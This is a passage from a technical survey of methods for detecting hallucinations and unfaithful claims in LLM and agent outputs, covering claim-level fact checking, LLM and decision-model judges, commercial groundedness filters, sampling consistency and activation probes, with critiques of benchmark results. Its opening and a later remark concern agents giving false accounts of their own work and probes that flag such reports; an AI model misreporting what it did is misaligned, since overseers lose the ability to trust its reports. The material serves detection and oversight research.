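| Report failures and limitations | 37.7 | 14.0 | 33.1 | 9.8 |

The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 40.6%, but this figure is in percentage points. The average rate fell from about 57% to 16%, a relative reduction of roughly 71%. Asking the agent to be honest achieved a good part of this reduction without any probe. The main comparisons do not include a test that gives the same review prompt to every run regardless of its risk score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining reduction comes from the probe and how much from asking the agent to look again.

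## Checking claims against evidence

FaithDetector compares each claim in a work report with the agent's records. Most checks that use documents as evidence work similarly. They derive from FActScore, which in 2023 established the practice of splitting a text into small facts and verifying each one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The finished text | Single claims | A claim disappears or changes meaning |
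| Make readable alone | Each claim and the text around it | A claim with names in place of "it" or "they" | The claim stays vague or gets the wrong name |
| Find evidence | The claim, plus documents or a search tool | Relevant passages | The deciding passage is missing or out of date |
| Give a verdict | The claim and the passages | Supported, contradicted or undetermined | The checker misreads the claim or the passage |
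| Combine | All the verdicts | A score or a single label | A serious error vanishes in an average |

Later stages can't repair earlier ones, so a false claim that the splitter drops goes unchecked.

### Splitting the text

Suppose a trial summary contains the sentence "It ran for 12 weeks at two clinics, and nobody dropped out." The splitter, usually an LLM, should return three claims: the trial ran for 12 weeks, the trial took place at two clinics, and nobody dropped out of the trial. If the claims left out the words "the trial", a search for evidence could match almost any study.

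LLMs seem to extract claims from text fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports errors in how 11 of 120 text segments (9%) were split into claims, most often a slight change of meaning. When the researchers corrected these splits by hand, the scores of those segments changed by 0.07 on average.

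Deciding how finely to split a statement is harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a statement with several parts was not split, and the checker passed it on evidence for only some of them. For example, a checker could pass "The drug reduced symptoms and had no side effects" on evidence only that the drug reduced symptoms.

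Splitting a claim too finely removes context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that a fixed template of who, what, when, where, why and how can break a short claim into pieces too vague to verify. It proposes judging each piece again alongside the full claim. This would help with a sentence such as "The drug works only in adults", since the fragment "the drug works" omits the restriction to adults.

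### Combining the verdicts

The usual support score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. In a hypothetical summary of the drug trial, the only error is the claim that nobody dropped out.

| Sentence | Claims | Supported claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trial enrolled 120 adults at two clinics. | 3 | 3 |
| They took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. | 3 | 3 |
| Symptoms improved more on the drug, and nobody dropped out. | 2 | 1 |
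| Side effects included nausea and headaches. | 2 | 2 |

Nine of the ten claims have support, so the score is 0.90. If the checker scores whole sentences instead, three of the four sentences pass and the score is 0.75. A checker that gives one label to the whole answer fails it. A writer could raise the claim-level score to 0.95 by adding ten trivial true claims without correcting the error.

Many systems need a single verdict on a compound claim, and that verdict can depend heavily on the rule for combining the labels of its parts. In one experiment, *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the claim whichever label most of its parts have, so a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part counts as supported. In another, it labels the whole claim refuted if any part is refuted, and undecided if no part is refuted but at least one is undecided.

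Requiring support for every claim catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, each independently, it will fail about 40% of ten-claim answers that contain no error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This may partly explain why *DecMetrics* (2025) found that checkers did slightly worse when every part of a claim needed support. The paper's own explanation is that splitting a claim into parts produces inessential claims that are hard to verify.

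Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a weighted score for reports by groups of agents. A claim backed by a tool result counts for more than one backed by inference. If W is the total weight of a group of claims, the score is

S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K)),

where G contains the grounded claims, U the ungrounded ones and X the contradicted ones. K contains "complementary" claims, which add another perspective without conflicting with anything. By default, a report passes at 0.80 or above. Between 0.65 and 0.80 an agent rewrites it, and below 0.65 the agents investigate again.

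Kamelhar calls ρ a contradiction penalty, but it can't exceed 1 and the experiments set it to 0.5, so a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded one. With equal weights, nine grounded claims and one ungrounded claim score 0.90, whereas nine grounded and one contradicted score 9/9.5, or 0.95. The trial summary would therefore score higher if the report contradicted its claim that "nobody dropped out" than if the report never mentioned dropouts.

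### Finding the evidence

Even when a task comes with a source, the checker has to find the relevant part of it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on answers written from source documents. On its own test set, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source material was longer than 5,000 characters. That is only two or three pages, and an agent's trajectory is often far longer.

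Some claims also need several sources. Checking "The drug costs less than its main rival" requires two prices, which may be on different pages. A checker that compares the claim with one page at a time will find that neither page supports it, although the two together do.

A search tool gives the checker more evidence but also introduces errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition* notes that better splitting can't compensate for poor retrieval, and that web pages from different dates make claims about things that change especially hard to check. The checker may reject a true claim because it found an old page.

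### Entailment classifiers, trained checkers and LLM judges

Three kinds of model can give the verdict.

| | Entailment classifier | Trained checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A passage and a claim | A source and a claim, sentence or summary | Instructions, the claim and any evidence that fits |
| Output | Entailed, neutral or contradicted | A support score or yes/no label | A verdict, often with a reason |
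| Examples | True-NLI | HHEM, MiniCheck | GPT-4o, gpt-6-sol |
| Cost | Low | Low, since small models can run locally | Higher, with a charge for each call |

Entailment classifiers come from research on whether one sentence follows from another. Their three labels correspond to supported, undetermined and contradicted. The method is still used with newer models. For example, *CREDENCE* adapts Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to assign the three labels.

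Trained checkers learn from examples of supported and unsupported text. Vectara released one such checker, HHEM, in 2023 and uses it to rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. By 2025 the ranking covered more than 130 models, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Another trained checker, MiniCheck, dates from 2024 and has versions with 355 million to 7 billion parameters.

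*FaithBench* (2024) tested all three kinds on deliberately difficult summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items a detector catches and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 50%. True-NLI scored 50.6%, one version of MiniCheck 55.0%, HHEM-2.1 55.7% and GPT-4o 56.3%. The authors include developers of HHEM, who had little reason to understate its score.

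Results are better on LLM-AggreFact, a broader collection of claims paired with sources. *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper about a rival checker, lists 77.4% for the largest MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. So a small checker could match a much larger model of its time, but GPT-4o is now old. Splitting text into separate claims didn't reliably help. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness*, the largest MiniCheck averaged 71.2% over four datasets with splitting and 73.5% without it.

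LLM judges are more flexible, because a developer can change what they check by changing the instructions. This also makes their results sensitive to wording. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates Jev, a model that picks a verdict from a fixed list and gives a probability for it, on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents. Jev's AUROC rose from 0.788 with a generic question to 0.880 with one about faithfulness to the source.

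### Negation, numbers and partial support

A judge can misread a retraction because the retracted claim still appears in the text. In one conversation from *Just Ask Jev*, a model accepted a planted detail about a "Halverson Institute report", then later retracted it, writing that the source didn't mention the report. Jev still gave a probability of 0.61 to 0.78 that the final reply was defective. The question was about each turn, which may have led Jev to count the earlier mistake.

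Judge models can also miss outright contradictions. Kamelhar tested several on claims from FEVER, a test set based on Wikipedia, and measured how many of the refuted claims each labelled as contradicted. GPT-5.4 labelled 31% of them as contradicted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15% each, and Claude Opus 4.7, on a larger sample, 6%. Opus often applied the "complementary" label instead, which *GSAR* counts in a report's favour.

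These catch rates are weak evidence about judges in general. The first three come from a sample of 50 claims, and the percentages are consistent with the judges catching 4 and 2 of 13 refuted claims. The search index also contained the test claims, so unless the software filtered them out, a search could return the claim under test as evidence for itself.

Numbers are difficult to check because changing one barely affects a similarity score, as Yadav found with agents' memories. A checker therefore has to compare the values themselves and sometimes calculate. For example, a report that gives 70 patients at one clinic and 50 at the other supports "120 patients", even though the number 120 doesn't appear in it.

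The instructions have to specify which verdict to give when the evidence only partly supports a claim. Otherwise, capable judges may disagree, as they seem to have done in Jeong's audit of biomedical citations.

Judges may also miss many hallucinations. *KG-Guard* (2026) tested detectors on answers drawn from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. On one test set, 85.3% of the answers that GPT-5-mini flagged were hallucinated, but it flagged only 45.3% of the hallucinated answers. A specialised model trained on the graph's structure had almost the same precision and flagged 81.3% of them.

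### LLM judges on real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested how well models detect hallucinations in real chatbot conversations. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Six open models then judged each answer using only the question and the answer, without sources. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

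| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Hallucinated answers missed | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 70 | 155 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9 | 49.8 | 126 | 107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 | 49.0 | 128 | 103 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 136 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 181 | 43 |

Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, 0.64. A judge that flagged all 800 answers would have an F1 of 0.48. The two smaller Qwen and Llama models were barely above that, at about 0.52, and Mistral-7B was below it, at 0.38.

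The benchmark uses a broad definition of hallucination that includes answers that do not match the request. For example, the annotators marked an answer as a hallucination because it described amphetamines when the user had asked how to make them. Such mismatches make up 85 of the 251 cases. The judges' instructions included the definitions, but a judge looking mainly for false statements could easily miss these cases.

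The labels are also uncertain. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations with moderate agreement (kappa 0.59), and one person labelled the other 200. All six judges are old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would miss an error.

### Decision models as judges

Decision models, such as Jev, give verdicts without writing any text. A newer study of current models, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, an ordinary LLM, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy for each type of error.

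| Type of error | Best decision model | Score (%) | gpt-6-sol (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Contradicts known facts | Perplexity Decider | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| Fabricated or unverifiable facts | gpt-6-luna | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Conflicts with or lacks support in the source | Perplexity Decider | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | Perplexity Decider | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | Perplexity Decider | 71.1 | 78.9 |

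The decision models were much cheaper. Checking 2,675 answers against their sources cost $0.09 with Perplexity Decider and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol. Perplexity Decider took about a third of a second per answer, and gpt-6-sol took two seconds.

On those same answers, three judges had almost identical balanced accuracy but made quite different errors. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

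| Judge | Missed, of 943 defective answers | Flagged, of 1,732 sound answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Decider | 297 | 55 |
| Jev | 194 | 249 |
| gpt-6-sol | 56 | 499 |

A pharmacist who must not overlook an unsupported dose would prefer gpt-6-sol, even though more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Someone using the check to block answers automatically might prefer Perplexity Decider, which rarely flags a sound answer but misses nearly a third of the defective ones. The same checker can also flag too little on one task and too much on another. Jev missed 81% of contradictions in one set of step-by-step reasoning, but when checking whether answers had followed their instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of those that had.

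The judges' stated confidence was only moderately useful for finding their errors. gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Most of the decision models were less overconfident.

Liu, Xue and colleagues also used confidence in a "cascade", where the strongest decision model judged each item first and passed those it was least confident about to another model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% both for fabricated facts and for conflicts with a source, about 2 to 3 points above gpt-6-sol and at no more than 3.3% of its cost. It improved detection of self-contradictions and broken instructions little or not at all. The researchers chose how many items to pass on using the same data on which they reported the scores. A check with separate data lowered the scores by at most about half a point, but they had still chosen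 the models and their order using the full sample.

The comparison may underrate gpt-6-sol, because the researchers asked it for a verdict without an explanation. A judge that first writes out its reasoning might do better on contradictions, though it would cost more. The study also used only one prompt for each task. GPT-4o had inserted some of the errors into otherwise sound answers, and *Rethinking Evaluation* reports that detectors did considerably worse on benchmarks whose errors had arisen naturally.

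### Shared errors, and what sources change

A judge model without sources can compare an answer only with what it learned in training. If it learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, it will probably accept it. Models from different companies may still share a mistake, because they were trained on much of the same public text.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. Ren and colleagues took the majority vote of Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on each answer, but it had a slightly lower F1 than Qwen alone. They infer that the models' errors are correlated.

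The published figures show that the errors the models shared were mostly false alarms, some of which could be mistakes in the human labels. If the three models had erred independently, their majority vote would have wrongly flagged about 63 sound answers, but it wrongly flagged 110. It missed 86 hallucinated answers, close to the 81 expected from independent errors. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the models tended to miss the same hallucinations, although this is still a reasonable concern when the same model writes and judges an answer.

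A judge that is given a source doesn't need to remember the fact, but it still has to use the source properly. For example, it can reject "210 adults" by checking the trial report. In the study of decision models, Jev scored 82.5% when checking answers against a source and 75.0% when checking facts from memory, while gpt-6-luna scored 64.0% and 77.8%. The two tasks used different datasets, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of having a source. A direct test would give the same judge the same claims with and without the evidence.

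With search, a judge can also check claims that cite no source, but its verdict then depends on what the search returns. The judge should therefore search independently of the writer, so that the two don't rely on the same outdated page.

### Groundedness filters sold with agent platforms

Cloud companies sell checks of this kind as "groundedness" filters. Microsoft's filter for its Azure platform compares a text with supplied sources and can correct the text to match them. In Microsoft's example, it changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to "v2.2". The filter supports only English. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers an equivalent in Amazon Bedrock, which requires a source and a user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. It scores each response and blocks those below a threshold set by the developer. AWS advises a higher threshold where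 errors would do more harm, such as in finance.

The vendors' own accuracy figures need careful reading. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" for a separate product that uses formal logic. That figure is a best case, and recognising correct responses is a different task from catching wrong ones.

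There appears to be no independent academic test of the Azure or Bedrock filters. The available tests come from companies that sell their own products. The most detailed is Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, which used 69 questions from healthcare professionals and official European documents about medicines. Seven LLMs answered each question, and people marked the unsupported passages in the 483 answers.

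Blue Guardrails reports an accuracy of 94.4% for its own product and between 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) and 62.3% (Bedrock's filter) for six rivals. Flagging nothing would give about 55%, which is higher than HHEM's score. The company instead cites the score for flagging every answer, about 45%, which makes the rivals look better than they were. But it also set the thresholds for Bedrock, HHEM and one other tool to maximise F1, which can lower accuracy. The Azure result covers only 294 answers because the filter could not process more than 55,000 characters of source text.

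The gap between 94.4% and 62.3% is large enough to need independent replication, because Blue Guardrails ran the test, supplied the benchmark and sells the winning tool. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own product first, at 0.77, but MiniCheck is close behind at 0.75. Microsoft's filter scored 0.65, HHEM 0.63 and Google's 0.50. Since MiniCheck was near the top in this test but among the weak tools in Blue Guardrails' test, neither ranking can be relied on for a different set of documents.

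A third company, Shelf, tested only Microsoft's filter in *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*. Shelf counted "permuted" answers as hallucinations, and the filter caught 35% of them with a precision of 73%.

*HalluGuard* lists IBM's Granite Guardian at 76.5% on the public benchmark LLM-AggreFact, just below MiniCheck. That benchmark pairs single claims with documents, so the score does not show how well Granite Guardian would check an agent's report against a long trajectory. The uses listed in Bedrock's documentation are similarly limited to summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions, plus reasoning and conversation in the Standard tier only.

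## Checking without evidence: repeated answers and internal signals

Some detectors look for signs that a model was guessing, without using sources or another model's knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. A model that had learned the date would probably have repeated it. Disagreement between answers is therefore a reason to suspect a guess, and a checker can detect it without access to the correct date.

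*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only the text of the answers. Grey-box detectors also use the probabilities the model gave to its words. White-box detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website is usually limited to black-box methods.

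### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT, a black-box detector from 2023, compares an answer with other answers from the same model. Suppose a model writes, without looking anything up, that the Harbour Museum dates from 1911. The check then has four steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several more times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. It splits the original answer into sentences.
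3. An entailment classifier estimates, for each sentence and each new answer, the probability that the new answer contradicts the sentence.
4. The average of these probabilities is the sentence's score, and a high score marks the sentence as suspect.

If the original sentence gives 1911, and six of ten new answers give 1911, three give 1921 and one gives 1908, four contradict the sentence. A perfect classifier would give the sentence a score of 0.4. If the sentence had given 1908 instead, nine answers would contradict it and its score would be 0.9.

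Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. The software again collects several answers, then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "It opened in 1911" and "The museum dates from 1911" form one group. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

For groups of six, three and one, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning would give 0. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which requires grey-box access.

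Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the answers 1911 and 1908 would both get 0.90, although SelfCheckGPT would rate 1908 as much more suspect. Entropy can therefore show that the model is unsure about a question, but not which answer is wrong. For a long report, the software would first have to turn each claim into a separate question.

### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers give the wrong year, 1921, the entropy is 0 and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction. The results would be the same if all ten gave the correct year, 1911. More samples would not help if the model kept answering 1921.

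Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) express this limit mathematically in *HalluGuard*, a paper about a detector that shares only its name with the trained checker discussed earlier. Let u* be a vector representing the meaning of the correct answer, u the vector for the model's answer, and E[u] the average over many repetitions. Then

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖.

The error in an answer is the difference between the model's average answer and the truth, plus the difference between this answer and the average. Repeating the question gives information only about the second difference. When ten answers agree on the same wrong year, the second difference is zero and the whole error is in the first.

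Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's faulty financial summaries, which nearly always agreed in this way. Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. Ten answers to "Name a painter from Delft" could all be correct but have the highest possible entropy because each names a different painter.

Comparing repeated answers is harder with agents, because their answers depend on what their tools returned. If the software repeats only the final write-up, every version uses the same search results and can repeat any error in them. Repeating the whole run would vary the searches, but ten runs of the museum task could also send the museum ten booking requests.

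### Training a probe on activations

Probes, like the ones that Elbadry and colleagues trained on outdated facts, can also predict from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers, and each vector contains 8,192 numbers. A common kind of probe, logistic regression, multiplies such a vector h by a set of weights w and converts the result to a probability:

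P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training sets w and b so that the formula separates sound answers from hallucinated ones, as labelled by people or another model. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, uses the last token's vector from a single layer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) introduce a more elaborate probe, DRIFT, in *PARALLAX*. It averages the vectors of an answer's tokens at four upper layers and takes the differences between layers as its input, which is 49,164 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B. A simpler version that joined the layers' vectors together did about as well. The choice of layer mattered more than how the vectors were combined. On HaluBench, a set of question-answering samples, a probe's AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%.

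A probe could catch an error that the model repeats every time, which a consistency test would miss, if the activations behind the error differ from those behind correct answers. The probe needs labelled examples to learn this difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores with just 250 labelled examples, but the labels may be useful only for similar material. DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, another question-answering set, but 0.327 after training on medical questions. The lower score means that the medical probe tended to rank sound answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

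A probe also needs white-box access, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers generally don't. Customers could have an open model read the closed model's answer and probe the open model instead, but the open model's activations would not show what happened inside the closed model when it wrote the answer.

With that access, probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that, once the activations are available, SAPLMA takes 111 milliseconds per question and DRIFT takes 1.2 seconds. SelfCheckGPT needs ten more answers per question, which they estimate take about ten minutes of processor time on a 70-billion-parameter model.

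### Answers leaked into the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six datasets to find out how much of the methods' published success is real. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11 models, they ran SAPLMA, SelfCheckGPT, DRIFT and a simpler version of DRIFT, using two datasets.

Their main criticism is that, in the format they examined, prompts from HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector can then succeed by recognising differences in wording, even if there is no sign of uncertainty in the model. These differences could be systematic in HaluEval because ChatGPT wrote its hallucinated samples (*HaluEval*, 2023).

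To measure the leak, they used a baseline that compares texts and has no access to the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The published formula is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights, with rarer words counting for more. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

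Taken literally, this formula can't produce an AUROC of 0.98. It gives one score to each pair of answers, so the correct and hallucinated answers in a pair would tie. If every question contributes one such pair, the AUROC is 0.5.

The paper does not specify how single answers were scored. The most natural method is to replace r_hal with the answer a and treat low similarity to the reference as a sign of hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has a similarity of 1 and "Tokyo" has a similarity of 0. This method would explain the 0.98 on HaluEval, but it would also give almost perfect scores on TruthfulQA unless the reference there was a different correct answer from the one being scored. The method may instead have been a classifier trained on the word weights alone.

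The 0.98 would be much stronger evidence of a leak if the baseline classified answers without the reference, which no detector has in ordinary use. If the baseline compared each answer with the reference, its success would show that the two answers contain different words, but not that a detector could tell from the wording which one was wrong.

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the baseline, the researchers replaced HaluEval's ready-made answers with freely generated ones, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But the leak doesn't affect every detector. With the answers in the prompt, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval and SelfCheckGPT 0.43. The problem comes from the format rather than the questions, so a study can avoid it by having models write their own answers to the same questions.

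### Scores without the leak

The prompts in the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, do not include a pair of candidate answers. The table shows the AUROC of eight methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Signal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DRIFT | Activations, with labels | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Activations, with labels | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Answer expectation | Activations before and after the answer, with labels | 0.97 | 0.57 |
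| Activation variance | Activations over ten answers, with labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | Activations after a prompt about truth, with labels | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MIND | Activations, without human labels | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Log-probability | Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Ten more answers | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes work on HaluBench. This result holds across models, with DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaging 0.88 over all twelve. On RAGTruth, 19 of the 21 methods with a score fall between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method falls in this range, but their own results put PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. They do not explain the 0.78, which would be the best result on their hardest dataset.

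Other inconsistencies reduce confidence in the figures. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in the table meant to verify them. The main text describes the repeated answers as random samples, but the appendix gives a temperature of 0 for all generation, which would make them nearly identical. If the appendix is right, methods that look for variation between answers had almost none to detect. INSIDE, which compares activations across several answers, had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as it would if it had given every answer the same score.

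### What HaluBench and RAGTruth measured

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, a collection of 15,000 samples from several fields. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 of them, half labelled as hallucinated. They report that an automated LLM judge assigned the labels. An AUROC of 0.91 on these labels therefore measures how well a probe predicts the judge's verdicts, including any mistakes.

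Wording may also account for part of the HaluBench result. The text baseline scored 0.77 there in the paper's results table, but about 0.50 in one of its figures. The answer-expectation probe's score of 0.97, the highest, raises a similar doubt because the paper describes the probe as requiring the answer to be in the prompt.

The probes also did about equally well on models of very different sizes. DRIFT scored 0.900 with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 0.915 with Llama-3.3-70B. One might expect larger differences if each probe were detecting gaps in its own model's knowledge. The similar scores fit better with probes that classify the text itself, much as a trained checker does.

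The samples are small for comparing weak detectors. The researchers held out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 answers from RAGTruth, with about 31 in the smaller class. A detector that guessed at random would score between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests this size, so the test could easily miss a weak but real signal. The published interval for DRIFT on HaluBench (0.889 to 0.938) is as narrow as all 500 answers would be expected to give, so the scores may come from cross-validation over the whole set. In that case, the range for random guessing on RAGTruth would be about 0.45 to 0.55.

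*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also measures whether answers are faithful to a source, which is not what these signals are best suited to detect. It contains 17,790 answers that models wrote from supplied documents or data. Human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with this material or added to it. An added statement counted as a hallucination even if it was true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the supplied data don't mention them. A model can be sure of such a claim, and right about it, even though the source doesn't support it.

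A model can also contradict a source without showing any sign of uncertainty. In one of the dataset's examples, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The answer said the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. If a model merges the two ranges the same way each time, repeating the question won't expose the error, but comparing the answer with the source will.

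RAGTruth's labels also don't match the models under test. The labelled answers were written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. New answers need new labels. *LUMINA* (2025), for instance, uses an additional set of Llama3-8B answers that other researchers had annotated, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe no such annotation. Either their models read answers written by older models, or the labels belonged to different answers from those under test. In both cases, the experiment does not test whether a model's activations reveal its own mistakes as it writes.

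### Higher scores on the same dataset

Two other studies from 2026 report much better results on RAGTruth. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each one as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The researchers excluded the abstentions.

The second study is *HalluGuard*. Its detector samples ten answers, takes a vector for each from the model's middle layer, and forms a matrix K from the similarities between them. The score is

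det(K) + log σ_max − log κ².

The determinant, det(K), is larger when the answers' vectors point in many different directions, and Zeng and colleagues use it to gauge whether the model's knowledge is adequate. The term σ_max is an upper limit on how much a small change at one step can grow at the next, and κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Both are meant to capture unstable reasoning. The method needs white-box access and ten answers, but no hallucination labels.

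The theory behind the first term is not settled. In the main text, the bound on the model's error falls as the determinant grows, but in the appendix it rises. The main evidence for the detector is therefore its test results. Its best result on RAGTruth is an AUROC of 0.846, with QwQ-32B.

That figure uses labels based on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE is a crude test of correctness because a right answer in different words can score low. With labels from an LLM judge instead, the detector's AUROC on QwQ-32B fell to 0.718. The table compares RAGTruth results from all three studies. The ranges cover the four models that Li and colleagues tested, and the last two columns are for QwQ-32B.

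| Detector | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues | *HalluGuard*, word-overlap labels | *HalluGuard*, LLM-judge labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | Not tested directly | 0.51–0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| MIND | 0.51 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
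| HalluGuard | Not tested | Not tested | 0.85 | 0.72 |

All three studies used RAGTruth's tasks, but they scored different answers and used different labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the human labels for older models' answers, while the other two studies had the tested models write new answers and labelled them automatically. The higher scores therefore weaken the broad claim that activations carry no useful signal when a model answers from documents, but they don't refute the narrower claim that these methods fail on RAGTruth's human labels. A better test would have current models write the answers and people label them.

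Li and colleagues' lower scores may also be too favourable. Their main results contain about 540 AUROC values, many of them close to 0.50 but none below it. Detectors with no signal should fall below 0.50 about as often as above it. They may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked answers the wrong way round, which a user could not do without labelled answers. This would hardly affect SAPLMA's results, which are well above 0.50.

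### Which failures leave a signal

These methods are well suited to detecting guesses. A model that doesn't know a birthday, a founding date or a paper's title may invent a different one each time, and its activations may differ from those it produces when it remembers a fact. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. SAPLMA scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering and 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries, while semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 and 0.52 to 0.56 respectively. Probes did best on tool calls, where SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93. That is promising for agents, though the test covered only the calls, not reports of what they achieved.

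Comparing repeated answers is a poor way to detect overgeneralisation because a model may habitually omit the same condition from every summary. A probe trained on overgeneralised summaries might help, but a high score on a general hallucination test doesn't show that a probe can detect a missing condition. Agents' false reports about their work can be just as consistent, although MCAIR's probe had some success detecting them after training on examples.

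Errors from outdated sources are even harder to detect. If the museum's page gives 9 a.m., an agent that copies the time correctly will write 9 a.m. in every version of its report and have good reason to be confident. Elbadry and colleagues found that a probe may be able to recognise an old value recalled from training, but here the model has read the page correctly and may have no information about the new opening time. A developer who skipped further checks whenever the entropy was low would miss this error, and the teacher would still arrive an hour early.

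## Finding the step where an agent went wrong

When a detector flags a wrong answer, the developer still has to search the whole run, because the answer seldom shows where the error began.

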